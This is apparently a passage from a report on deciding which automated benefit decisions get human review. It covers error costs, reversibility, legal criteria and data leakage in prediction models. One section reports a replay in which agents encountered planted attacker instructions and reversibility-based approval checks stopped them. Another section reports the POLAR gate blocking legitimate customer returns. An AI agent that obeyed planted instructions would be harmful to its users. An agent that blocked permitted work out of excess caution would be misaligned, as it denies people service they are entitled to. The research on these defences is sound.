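Reversibility affects the cost of an error, one of the two main quantities in the cost rule. Unlike confidence, disagreement and evidence consistency, it does not help the agency estimate the other, which is how likely a decision is to be wrong. A permanent deletion of a claimant's documents may be what the claimant asked for, while a reminder email that the agency could correct within minutes may give the wrong date.

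If the agency trains a routing rule to predict which past decisions were wrong, the rule may give reversibility almost no weight, because irreversible decisions aren't necessarily wrong more often than others. A ranking test such as the AUROC would make reversibility look useless for the same reason. The agency should therefore estimate the chance of an error and the harm it would cause separately, then multiply them.

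### Severity, reversibility and detection

Severity is the harm an error does if it stands. Reversibility determines how much of that harm remains after somebody corrects the error. The cost also depends on the chance that anyone notices in time, so

expected cost of an error = chance of correction × cost if corrected + (1 − chance of correction) × cost if not corrected.

Suppose the system proposes to pay a monthly benefit in case A. If the payment is too high, the agency can deduct the excess from later payments. The system proposes to refuse an emergency payment for overdue rent in case B. A claimant who loses a flat because of a wrong refusal may not get it back, even after a successful appeal.

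| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if nobody corrects the error | 1,100 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Cost if somebody corrects it | 100 euros | 3,000 euros |
| Chance of correction in time | 90% | 50% |
| Expected cost of an error | 200 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Chance that the system is wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Average saving from review | 56 euros | 120 euros |

With reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time, review saves an average of 56 euros on A (28% of 200) and 120 euros on B (3% of 4,000). Both savings exceed the 20 euros that a review costs, but if only one case can be reviewed, it should be B. A rule that ranked the cases by confidence would pick A, which is six times as likely to be wrong. Review breaks even at a 12% chance of error for A and 2.5% for B.

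The agency can sometimes reduce these costs instead of reviewing the decision. Suppose it persuades landlords to hold a flat while an appeal is pending, so that a corrected refusal costs only 100 euros. Suppose it also simplifies appeals, so that 90% of wrong refusals are corrected in time. The expected cost of an error in B then falls from 4,000 to 590 euros. Review would save about 18 euros, which is less than the review itself costs, although the worst outcome would be just as severe as before.

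Noticing an error helps only if someone can still act on it. A deleted file with a 30-day backup is recoverable if a claimant complains within a week, but not if the mistake goes unnoticed until an annual audit. Errors by software agents may be especially hard to notice in time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that an agent often fills gaps in its information with assumptions it doesn't record, then bases later steps on them.

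### The value of waiting

An irreversible decision also removes the chance to use information that arrives later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If development is permanent and people may later learn more about the area's value, comparing expected benefits and costs today favours development too much, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later. This is true even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

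Suppose the agency's software proposes to delete a set of old records. Storing them costs 50 euros a month for another ten months, so deleting them saves 500 euros. A court will rule next month on whether the agency needs the records, and there is a 10% chance that it does. Replacing them would cost 2,000 euros.

- If the agency deletes the records now, it gains an average of 500 − 200 = 300 euros.
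- If it waits for the ruling and deletes them only when it does not need them, it gains an average of 0.9 × 450 = 405 euros.

Deleting the records now looks better than keeping them for all ten months, which gains nothing. Waiting a month for the ruling is better still, even though it costs a month's storage. If no ruling were coming, the same delay would reduce the average gain to 250 euros. Delay is valuable only if something useful can happen in the meantime, such as a ruling, the arrival of a missing document or a competent review.

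Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, describe a similar problem for AI agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. Once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions, no plan can fully satisfy them. Zhai and colleagues suggest redesigning tools so that their effects are easier to undo, or moving irreversible steps to the end of the task. In simulated planning tasks, an agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting step did about as well as one that started again. The agent that started again wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

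Waiting can be irreversible too. If the agency holds the emergency rent claim for two weeks and the eviction takes place in the first, it can no longer prevent the eviction. When waiting carries this risk, the agency needs an interim action that it can undo, such as paying one month's rent while a caseworker examines the claim. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends the same approach in computer security, where an attack may move too fast for a person to approve each response. For instance, a system could block a suspicious source at once and have the block expire automatically.

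### A weighted score or a fixed rule

The calculation for A and B combines the signals into one weighted score. The agency uses confidence, disagreement and evidence consistency to help estimate the AI's chance of error, then subtracts the reviewer's chance of error, based on the reviewer's record. Severity, reversibility and detection determine how much harm an error would do. The agency then ranks decisions by how much harm it expects review to prevent. Alternatively, a fixed rule can require a person to review every irreversible action, whatever its chance of error.

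The weighted score makes better use of a limited budget if its estimates are right, but small mistakes in them can change the ranking. B's saving would fall to A's 56 euros if its chance of error were 3.4% instead of 5%, or if an error cost about 1,870 euros instead of 4,000. Few systems have enough test cases to tell 3.4% from 5% for a rare kind of decision. Reasonable people may also disagree by more than a factor of two about the cost of losing a home.

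Suppose the agency's software proposes 300 permanent deletions a day, and a wrong one costs 4,000 euros. The system estimates a 5% chance of error for 100 of them and 1% for the other 200. At 1%, the system appears more reliable than the reviewers, so the weighted score selects only the first 100 for review. The table shows the daily gain from review if the 1% estimate is right and if it is badly wrong.

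| True chance of error in the 200 deletions | Weighted score (100 reviews) | Fixed rule (300 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as estimated | 10,000 euros | −2,000 euros |
| 6% | 10,000 euros | 38,000 euros |

The fixed rule therefore works like insurance against confident errors. Its price is 12,000 euros a day when the estimates are right.

That price is probably too high, because the basic cost rule assumes that every reviewer mistake costs 4,000 euros. Wrongly stopping a deletion does little harm, since the agency can delete the file tomorrow. Suppose that mistake costs 50 euros, and reviewers wrongly stop 2% of correct deletions and miss 2% of wrong ones. Reviewing a deletion with a 1% chance of error then prevents an average loss of about 39 euros and causes one of about 1 euro. After subtracting 20 euros for the review, the gain is about 18 euros, so even these deletions are worth reviewing.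 The case for a fixed rule is much stronger when a reviewer's usual mistake keeps an option open.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian favour fixed rules for steps that create a binding commitment or have a large effect. They argue that an organisation's policy should specify which tools need approval, because a model may misjudge the stakes from the wording of a request. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, enforced checks for missing information, unverified facts and missing approval blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. The checks also hindered some legitimate work, with usability ranging from 75% to 92% on scenarios with proper authorisation.

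Ghanem's framework requires a person's approval when an action either has serious consequences or is hard to undo, provided there is time for an informed review. Disconnecting a live server, for example, needs approval unless the organisation has tested automatic restoration. But Ghanem also argues, from research on complacency, that people who must approve many actions will catch fewer errors than people who audit a sample of actions within tight limits. This is a serious objection to reviewing every irreversible action, including harmless ones.

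A sensible compromise is to reserve review places for decisions that are both hard to undo and costly if wrong, and to rank the rest by expected saving. In the earlier example, on the day with 200 legally required reviews, reserving another 100 places would leave 200 for the ranking.

### Reversibility in law

Article 7 of the EU AI Act includes reversibility among eleven criteria that the European Commission must consider before adding a use of AI to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Others include the intensity of the harm, a person's ability to override the system, and the availability of effective redress. The article takes effect for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027.

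The reversibility criterion takes account of the technical means of correcting an outcome, but an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easy to correct or reverse. This exception prevents a developer from arguing that a harmful decision is low-risk because software can change the record back. It also makes reversibility depend partly on severity, so the Act is a poor model for a score that needs to measure the two separately. Article 7 classifies uses of AI rather than individual decisions, so an agency could not use it directly to choose which of two claims to review.

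Canada goes further by linking impact to the role of people in federal decisions. Departments answer the 65 risk questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and their total score places a system at one of four levels. The current tool, dated May 2026, accounts for both the duration and the reversibility of decisions. The last two columns of the table come from the 2023 wording of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

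| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

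The consultation draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept this progression and the requirement that a human make the final decision at the top two levels. It also proposed that people be able to override systems at the lower levels.

In the Canadian approach, a weighted score determines a system's level, and a fixed rule ties each level to a human role. But adding up the answers can hide irreversibility. The questions about impact are worth at most 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the maximum on all of them and zero on everything else would score 31%, which is Level II. Real systems would score points elsewhere, but irreversible effects alone cannot put a system at Level III. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing how reversible an effect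 is lowers the score.

### Five classes for software agents

A department can assess a whole system in advance, but a software agent may read a file, edit a database and send an email within a minute. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi classify each action separately, assuming it succeeds as requested. The examples in the table show each tool's usual class, but the details of a request can change it.

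| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Saving a version of a program's code | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
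| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Running a command that changes a database | Never act without authorization |

An action the classifier does not recognize counts as R4, so in this scheme ignorance leads to more caution.

An agent can exactly restore an earlier state only if three conditions hold. The agent or its software must have a complete record of that state. The agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change to a claimant's file could meet the first condition, but it would not help an agent that lacks permission to restore the file.

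Restoring the exact original can still do damage if someone else has since worked on the same material. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file and then simulated a later edit by a colleague. Restoring the original file erased the colleague's work in every such test. A method that merged the changes preserved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. A standard undo command for saved code also failed to restore the markers of an unfinished merge. An agency should therefore test its undo procedures under realistic conditions before relying on them to reduce review.

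Assigning the classes is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools, many of which came with labels from their developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Translating these labels into the five classes gave a different result from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable labels, with a more cautious class for 85 and a less cautious one for 33. The labels have no equivalent of R2, so they do not distinguish an action that can be corrected at modest cost from one that has no remedy. For 61 tools, using the labels instead of the registry would change whether the agent had to ask for approval.

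These figures measure disagreement, not error, because the registry is a draft that AI helped to write. When Sufi reviewed a selection of its entries, 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious. Sufi had made most of these ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches, so the review was not an independent check either. Some differences came from unclear boundaries, such as whether to count an automatic notification that an outsider might see. The agency would need to settle such questions before its staff could assign classes consistently.

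The reversibility rule did not reduce the number of approval requests when Waghmare and Sufi applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Their version also required approval for sending information out after the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that distinguished reading from writing. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

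The extra requests helped in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a specific action. The reversibility rule would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. But the 11-case advantage disappeared when the researchers treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading rather than as a way for data to leak out. The replay also could not show whether people would have refused the harmful requests.

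### A graded score

Classes treat all compensable actions alike, although one may lose 2% of a payment and another 40%. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. For each tool, a specialist records in advance which other actions could undo its effects. The software then looks for a complete sequence of undo steps and scores each one:

- An exact undo step receives the specialist's confidence in it, which can be as high as 1.
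- A partial remedy receives that confidence multiplied by (1 − the share lost). With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.855.
- An irreversible effect, or one outside the system, receives 0.

The score for the whole sequence is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. A sequence with steps at 0.99 and 0.855 scores 0.855 and passes, but adding a step at 0 would block it. This rule prevents several easy steps from offsetting an impossible one. But it also gives three steps at 0.855 the same score as one, even though three partial remedies may leave a larger loss.

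Kang and colleagues tested POLAR in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Across six models, most of them small, average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points with four models. For the retailer, GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, though customers may have wanted them.

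The airline gains may not come from the reversibility score. In a separate experiment with one model, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact undo steps. The airline's tools had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it improved the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Neither figure measures harm, and refusing an action is different from sending it to a reviewer. Still, the experiments show that refusing actions because they are hard to undo can block many legitimate requests.

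### When an undo leaves something behind

Suppose an agent emails a claimant's medical report to the wrong employer and deletes the message an hour later. If the employer has already read it, deleting it restores the mailbox but doesn't undo the disclosure. Deletion may still prevent others from reading the report. But the routing rule applies before the agent sends the message, when nobody knows who will read it, so the rule should treat the disclosure as irreversible. The agency could also delay outgoing messages by ten minutes, so that a message can be cancelled before anyone outside the agency receives it.

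An appointment reminder cannot be unsent either. If a mistake in one costs 5 euros, a 20-euro review is not worthwhile even if every reminder is wrong. A fixed rule to review all irreversible actions would send these reminders to reviewers along with the medical reports.

A refund may not fully reverse an error. If the agency wrongly takes 300 euros from a claimant and returns it two weeks later, the claimant may already have paid an overdraft fee and missed the rent. The refund compensates for the error only if it covers those losses too. The agency can issue that refund itself, but if it pays 300 euros to the wrong person, the money is hard to recover because that person or a bank must cooperate. Delay also causes harm that returning the money doesn't undo. Australia refunded people after Robodebt, but they had already spent years under false debts.

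An agency should judge how reversible a benefit suspension is by what happens to the claimant. A caseworker can restore the payments and add the arrears, but a claimant who went six weeks without income may already have lost their home. If the suspension harmed the claimant's health, it would not count as easily reversible under Article 7, however simple the correction was for the agency. The agency should set a review deadline that falls before the loss becomes permanent.

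The agency could also keep paying during a six-week investigation. Suppose this costs 1,200 euros per claimant and the agency recovers half of any money it should not have paid. A wrong suspension costs 100 euros if the claimant keeps the flat and 3,000 euros in the 10% of cases where the claimant loses it, an average of 390 euros. If 20% of suspicions prove correct, continuing to pay loses an average of 120 euros per case and suspending loses 312. If 80% prove correct, the averages are 480 and 78 euros, so suspending loses less.

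## Leakage and outcomes recorded after the decision

Confidence, disagreement, conflicting documents and reversibility are all available before a decision takes effect. In the agency's archive of past claims, staff kept adding to each file afterwards, recording who appealed, who complained and which refusals the agency later reversed. These entries often predict errors better than any pre-decision signal because many of them are consequences of errors, but a new claim does not have them yet.

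*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the answer a model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) explain in *Medical Data Mining* that what counts as legitimate depends on the problem. For a routing rule, the test for every input is whether the rule could have read its value at the moment of routing. An appeal against today's decision fails this test, but the result of the same claimant's appeal last year passes because it was already on file when the case was routed.

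### An appeal field that finds every error

Suppose the archive holds 10,000 claims and the agency later overturned its decision on 400 of them. Assume for simplicity that these were the only errors. One field gives the date of the claimant's appeal. It is filled in for all 400 overturned decisions and for 600 others, where the appeal failed. Reviewing every claim with an appeal date would catch every error in the archive, and 40% of the reviews would find one.

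When the rule goes live, it has to route each claim before the decision takes effect, so nobody has appealed yet. The appeal field is therefore blank on every claim, and the rule sends none of them to human review.

The next table compares the appeal rule with a rule without leakage, whose picks are wrong 20% of the time, when each can fill the agency's 500 review places. The costs are the same as before. The appeal rule picks its 500 at random from 1,000 candidates in the archive.

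| Rule | Errors caught, archive | Gain, archive | Errors caught, live | Gain, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal field | 200 | 66,000 euros | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-decision signals | 100 | 26,000 euros | 100 | 26,000 euros |

An agency that compared the two rules on its archive would choose the useless one.

Adding the appeal field can also spoil a good model. None of the 9,000 archived claims with a blank appeal field was an error, so a model that uses the field alongside confidence and conflicting documents can learn that a blank means the decision is safe. In live use the appeal field is always blank, so the model may give a low chance of error even to claims with obvious contradictions.

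Testing on held-back cases, the usual precaution, does not expose the problem. If the agency sets aside 2,000 of the archived claims, about 200 of them will have an entry and about 80 of those will be errors, which is 40% again. Claudia Perlich, a co-author of both works on leakage, says in an interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, that a test set drawn from the same data has the same fault. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about any input that exists during training but not in use, which can make a model look acceptable when nobody can deploy it.

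### How later facts get into a file

An appeal happens after the decision, so anyone who considers the order of events can spot the leak. IBM's *What is data leakage in machine learning?* gives a similar example from card payments. The data for a fraud model may include a column for chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses after the customer disputes them. The model has to judge the payment before any chargeback exists.

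Leakage is harder to notice in fields that someone changes later, because the field existed at the time of the decision but held a different value. Suppose a claim form said "employed" on the day of the refusal, and a caseworker changed it to "self-employed" after the appeal. If the archive keeps only the latest version, a model can learn that the system makes few mistakes about people recorded as employed, when staff have actually moved those mistakes into the self-employed category.

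Rosset and colleagues met this problem when predicting which companies would buy IBM's products. They wanted to use the text of each company's website but had only the current version. The names of products such as Websphere appeared on the sites of companies that had already bought them. They deleted the obvious words by hand and warned that subtler ones could remain.

Running totals can leak in the same way. A count of the agency's phone calls with a claimant includes calls about the appeal, which come after the decision. In Perlich's example, a model for finding Amazon customers who might buy jewellery gave its highest rankings to people who had spent nothing in any other category. Customers enter the database only by buying something, so anyone with no other purchases must already have bought jewellery.

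Deleting the outcome from the data can still leave a trace of it. The organisers of a 2008 contest asked for predictions of pneumonia from hospital records, and removed the pneumonia codes from the files. Some records then showed that the patient had a medical condition but listed none, and those were pneumonia cases. Rosset and colleagues estimated that this gap alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the contest's runner-up. Their winning model scored 0.88 whether or not they gave it the gap as a separate input, so it was probably already using the gap through its other inputs. A team could have built such a model without knowing that it relied on a leak.

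Finally, a file can contain traces of someone's earlier reaction to the case. *controlling leaks* describes a model that seemed to recognize cancerous moles in photographs. Dermatologists had placed small rulers beside the moles they suspected, and the model had learned to detect the rulers. Because its output depended on the doctors' suspicions, it would be no help with a mole that no doctor had examined.

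A routing archive can contain all of these.

| Field | Why it goes with errors | When the value appears |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | People appeal more often when a refusal is wrong | After the decision |
| Overturned decision | It records the error itself | After the appeal |
| Chargeback | Customers dispute payments they did not make | After the payment |
| Complaint | Errors cause complaints | After the decision |
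| Review duration | Reviewers may spend longer on a file with a mistake | During review, so after routing |
| Old routing flag | An earlier rule or person already suspected the claim | When the earlier rule ran |

The old routing flag is a borderline case. If the new rule replaces the old one, the flag will no longer exist, so the new rule can't use it. If the agency keeps running the old rule and reads its result first, the flag is an ordinary pre-decision signal.

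The way the agency assembles the archive can also leak the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes hospital data that follow patients with sepsis only until the sepsis begins, but follow other patients until they go home. The length of the record then reveals which patients developed sepsis. The agency would make the same mistake if it copied overturned claims as they stood on the day of the appeal and all other claims as they stand today.

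### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

Hospitals in the United States assign diagnosis codes to each stay for billing, and staff finalize them only after the patient has left or died. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these codes alone could "predict" death in hospital, using 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The patient died in 2% of admissions.

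On later admissions, the best of three models had an AUROC of 0.976 for ranking patients who died above survivors. It beat published models that used many other kinds of data from the same records. The strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. None of these helps a doctor who wants a warning on the day of admission, when the file may list only "abdominal pain". The agency's appeal field has an AUROC of 0.97 on the archive and 0.5 on live claims, counting ties as half.

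One of the models also relied on a code for a superficial eye injury, its 17th most important input. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a predictor of survival. An auditor who checked only the field names would probably have approved it.

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs, which the databases' documentation warns against. The review does not show how much the codes improved each of the 37 models, and some diagnoses, such as a broken leg or long-standing diabetes, would have been known on arrival. The review also covers only one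 family of databases, though Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as bad in private hospital data, which outsiders can't inspect.

Keeping only the codes that the hospital marked as present on admission would not remove the leakage, because staff add that mark after they assign the codes, at the end of the stay. Codes from earlier stays are safer, as long as nobody edits them later in a dispute with an insurer.

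### Warnings that follow the doctor's suspicion

An input can be available at the time of prediction and still make a model look more useful than it is. Epic, which sells patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version scored patients every 20 minutes and used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

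Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each stay's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that a clinician had recognized the problem.

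| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the scores were no better than random, and flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, so even the 0.62 includes credit for many warnings that came too late to give clinicians new information.

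The agency faces the same problem if caseworkers can hold a claim before the rule runs. Suppose a caseworker holds a claim because the payslip looks forged, and the rule then reads the hold and sends the claim to review. The rule would seem to have found an error that the caseworker had already found. The agency should therefore measure the rule on claims that nobody had questioned before it ran.

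Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when the researchers excluded scores produced after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so false alarms remained common.

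These figures do not measure the improvement since Kamran and colleagues' study, because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently. The original version also did better in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier outside tests of that version. But the new version beat the original at all four health systems, including on scores produced before clinicians reacted.

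*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) repeated Kamran and colleagues' test with the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Under the definition the model was trained on, the AUROC was 0.89. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower it. This is limited reassurance, because that definition itself dates the start of sepsis from a culture or antibiotics. Under a definition based on vital signs and organ function, the same restriction lowered the AUROC slightly. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test order reduced the 0.89 to 0.75. The new version therefore seems to give some warnings before doctors suspect sepsis, but how many depends on which order counts as the first suspicion.

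More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's count.

### Outcome words in free text

The agency can leave an appeal date out of the rule by deleting one column. A caseworker's notes may also mention the appeal, but deleting them would remove useful information, such as a description of the claimant's job. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (Chhetri, Baitullah and Das, 2026) tests masking the revealing words instead. The system it describes sorts Texas crash reports into three levels of injury and sends the least confident cases to a person. Police officers write the reports after the crash, so the text may reveal the level of injury, for example by mentioning that an ambulance took someone to hospital.

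Chhetri and colleagues chose in advance 22 expressions that revealed the level of injury. Software then added up to 75 words and phrases that contained a root related to injury or emergency response and were strongly tied to one level of injury, including some the first list had missed, such as "were transported" and "university hospital". Three models that read the text were tested with and without these expressions masked. Masking lowered each model's average F1 by only 0.011 to 0.017, in one case from 0.539 to 0.522. The effect on severe crashes was larger. The model that read only the text found 24 of the 73 severe or fatal crashes in the test before masking and 20 afterwards.

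The small overall fall could mean that most of the useful information was legitimate, or that the mask missed many clues. Chhetri and colleagues describe the text as leakage-controlled, not leakage-free. Which words count as leaks again depends on when the case is routed. A dispatcher choosing which crashes to attend to first has no report to read, but for an office sorting finished reports, "were transported" is ordinary evidence.

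The study then used the masked predictions to select the least confident 20% of cases for human review. Removing those cases raised the average F1 on the rest from 0.522 to 0.560. But the published figures imply that the selection included only 9 of the 45 severe crashes that the model had underrated, which were its most serious mistakes. A random 20% of cases would have included about as many. Nobody reviewed the selected cases, so the study doesn't show how many errors people would have corrected.

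### An audit before training

These studies suggest a procedure that the agency can follow before it trains a routing rule:

1. Fix the routing moment exactly. For the agency, it might be the point after the software has read the documents and proposed a decision, and before any payment or letter goes out.
2. Find out when the rule could first have read each value. Ramadan and colleagues recommend the storage time, when the record system saved the value, because other dates can mislead. If an employer's letter bears the date 3 March but staff scanned it on 20 March, a rule that ran on 10 March could not have used it.
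3. Rebuild each file as it stood at the routing moment, from a log of changes if the database overwrites old values. If no log exists, start saving a copy of the inputs whenever the current rule runs.
4. Sort doubtful fields into tiers by risk, before seeing any results, and train the model again without each tier.
5. Freeze the model and its threshold, and test both on later claims whose inputs the agency saved at the time.

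Suspicion of good results helps at every step. The score that should raise suspicion depends on the task, and *Leakage in data mining* gives no single threshold. Perlich says in the interview that an AUROC above 0.55 for predicting the stock market would mean something was wrong. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of students who drop out of engineering courses, reports that the first models were implausibly perfect. An investigation found two administrative fields that the university had filled in after the outcome, so the study removed them and rebuilt the data with a strict cut-off date.

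Even a field that should be useless can be worth testing. In a 2008 contest on detecting breast cancer, Rosset and colleagues found that patients' identity numbers predicted the disease. Of the patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with less than 2% of the others. The organisers had combined data from different sources, and the numbers showed which source a patient came from. Perlich argues that dropping the number would not have solved the problem, because a model could probably recognize the source from the shades of grey in the images. Including it showed that the data were unfit for building a real detector.

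In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) show what the tiers can reveal. They trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a 2022 American health survey.

| Inputs | AUROC across the ten models |
|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.891–0.893 |
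| Without a diagnosis of angina or heart disease, or a chest scan | 0.840–0.844 |
| Also without a previous stroke | 0.831–0.836 |
| Only 15 facts that people can report without a clinician | 0.818–0.823 |

Two fields accounted for about 0.05 of every model's score, while the choice among ten models, from simple regression to large neural networks, changed the score by less than 0.005. An agency in this position should spend its time examining the history of those two fields instead of looking for a better model.

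Bin Tareaf and colleagues also applied frozen models to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, and the AUROC fell by less than 0.002. This shows that the models, which did not use the two suspect fields, remained stable for a year. But a test on later data would not necessarily have exposed those fields, because the 2023 survey also asked people about their diagnoses after the event. Testing the agency's rule on next year's archive has the same problem, because that archive will also include appeals filed after the decisions. The agency has to run the new rule for a while without acting on its predictions, save its inputs and predictions when each case is routed, and compare the predictions with the outcomes when they arrive. On the first day, the agency would see that the appeal field is blank at routing.

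### What a fall in accuracy can prove

Accuracy can fall in step 4 whether the agency removes a leak or a good signal, so the drop alone doesn't show that a field is a leak. Lasko and colleagues point out that removing any information the other inputs don't supply can be expected to make a model worse. If the agency dropped the mismatch between payslips and payroll records, for example, its rule would catch fewer errors, but the mismatch isn't a leak because both documents were on file before the decision.

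Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) faced this ambiguity in *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring*, with a model that judges the condition of steam traps, the valves that drain water from steam pipes. They first removed the fields that clearly revealed the answer, including earlier predictions and routing flags, which left 108 inputs and an average F1 of 0.88. Removing 27 more suspect inputs reduced the average F1 to 0.50. The training labels came from rules applied to the same sensors that fed the model, so the 27 inputs may have let the model reconstruct those rules, but they may also have carried real information about the valves. Malet and colleagues conclude that only independent records of faults could settle the question.

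It is also unclear whether the angina answers in the heart survey leak the outcome. Doctors can diagnose angina years before a heart attack or while treating one, and the survey answers that the models used do not show which came first. A diagnosis made before the heart attack would be a legitimate and valuable input for predicting it. In the sepsis study, moving the cut-off earlier also left the model with fewer test results, which could lower its score even without leakage. Kamran and colleagues recognized this and ran further comparisons to account for the amount of data.

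Unchanged accuracy after a field is deleted also doesn't show that the rule is free of leakage. If the agency deletes the appeal date, for example, the number of letters on file may still indicate an appeal. To judge whether a field leaks, the agency needs to know who enters the value, when, and in response to what. If nobody there can find this out, the field should stay out of the live rule until a silent run has shown what it contains at the moment of routing and whether it helps.

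### Outcomes as labels and audit data

Unlike the inputs, a rule's training labels have to come from after the decision. Rosset and colleagues describe this arrangement as inputs observed at one time and an answer that becomes known a fixed period later. The agency can set up its past claims this way, with inputs from the day of each decision and a label showing whether the agency reversed it within, say, twelve months.

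The period for counting reversals has to be the same length for every claim, and it has to have ended before the model is trained. Suppose 4% of claims are eventually reversed, and half of those reversals take more than three months. Among claims that the agency decided three months ago, the archive would show reversals on only 2%, and the other half of the errors would be labelled "correct". A model trained on these labels would underestimate the risk of error in recent kinds of claim.

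Appeals are imperfect labels even after the full appeal period, because they reveal errors only among people who appealed, and the officials who decide them can be wrong. They are still useful for checking a rule after it goes live. If the agency reverses 9% of its unreviewed refusals of self-employed people and 2% of its other unreviewed refusals, the system's confidence is probably too high for self-employed people. The agency can then recalibrate the scores for next month's claims without using appeals as an input to the rule.

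## Manual judgements as inputs and as training labels

The agency's staff also look at many files that never lead to an appeal, and record their judgements. A routing rule could use these manual judgements too.

Suppose a caseworker interviews a self-employed claimant in March and notes that she seems unsure of her income. In April the system proposes to refuse her claim, the rule sends the refusal for review, and a reviewer overturns it. In June the agency retrains the rule on past claims, including hers.

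The rule could have used the caseworker's note as an input in April. Using the reviewer's verdict as an input for the same claim would be leakage, but the verdict can serve as a training label in June. The agency therefore has to decide whether such notes are worth using as inputs and whether such verdicts are good enough to train on.

### What Rotterdam's caseworkers recorded

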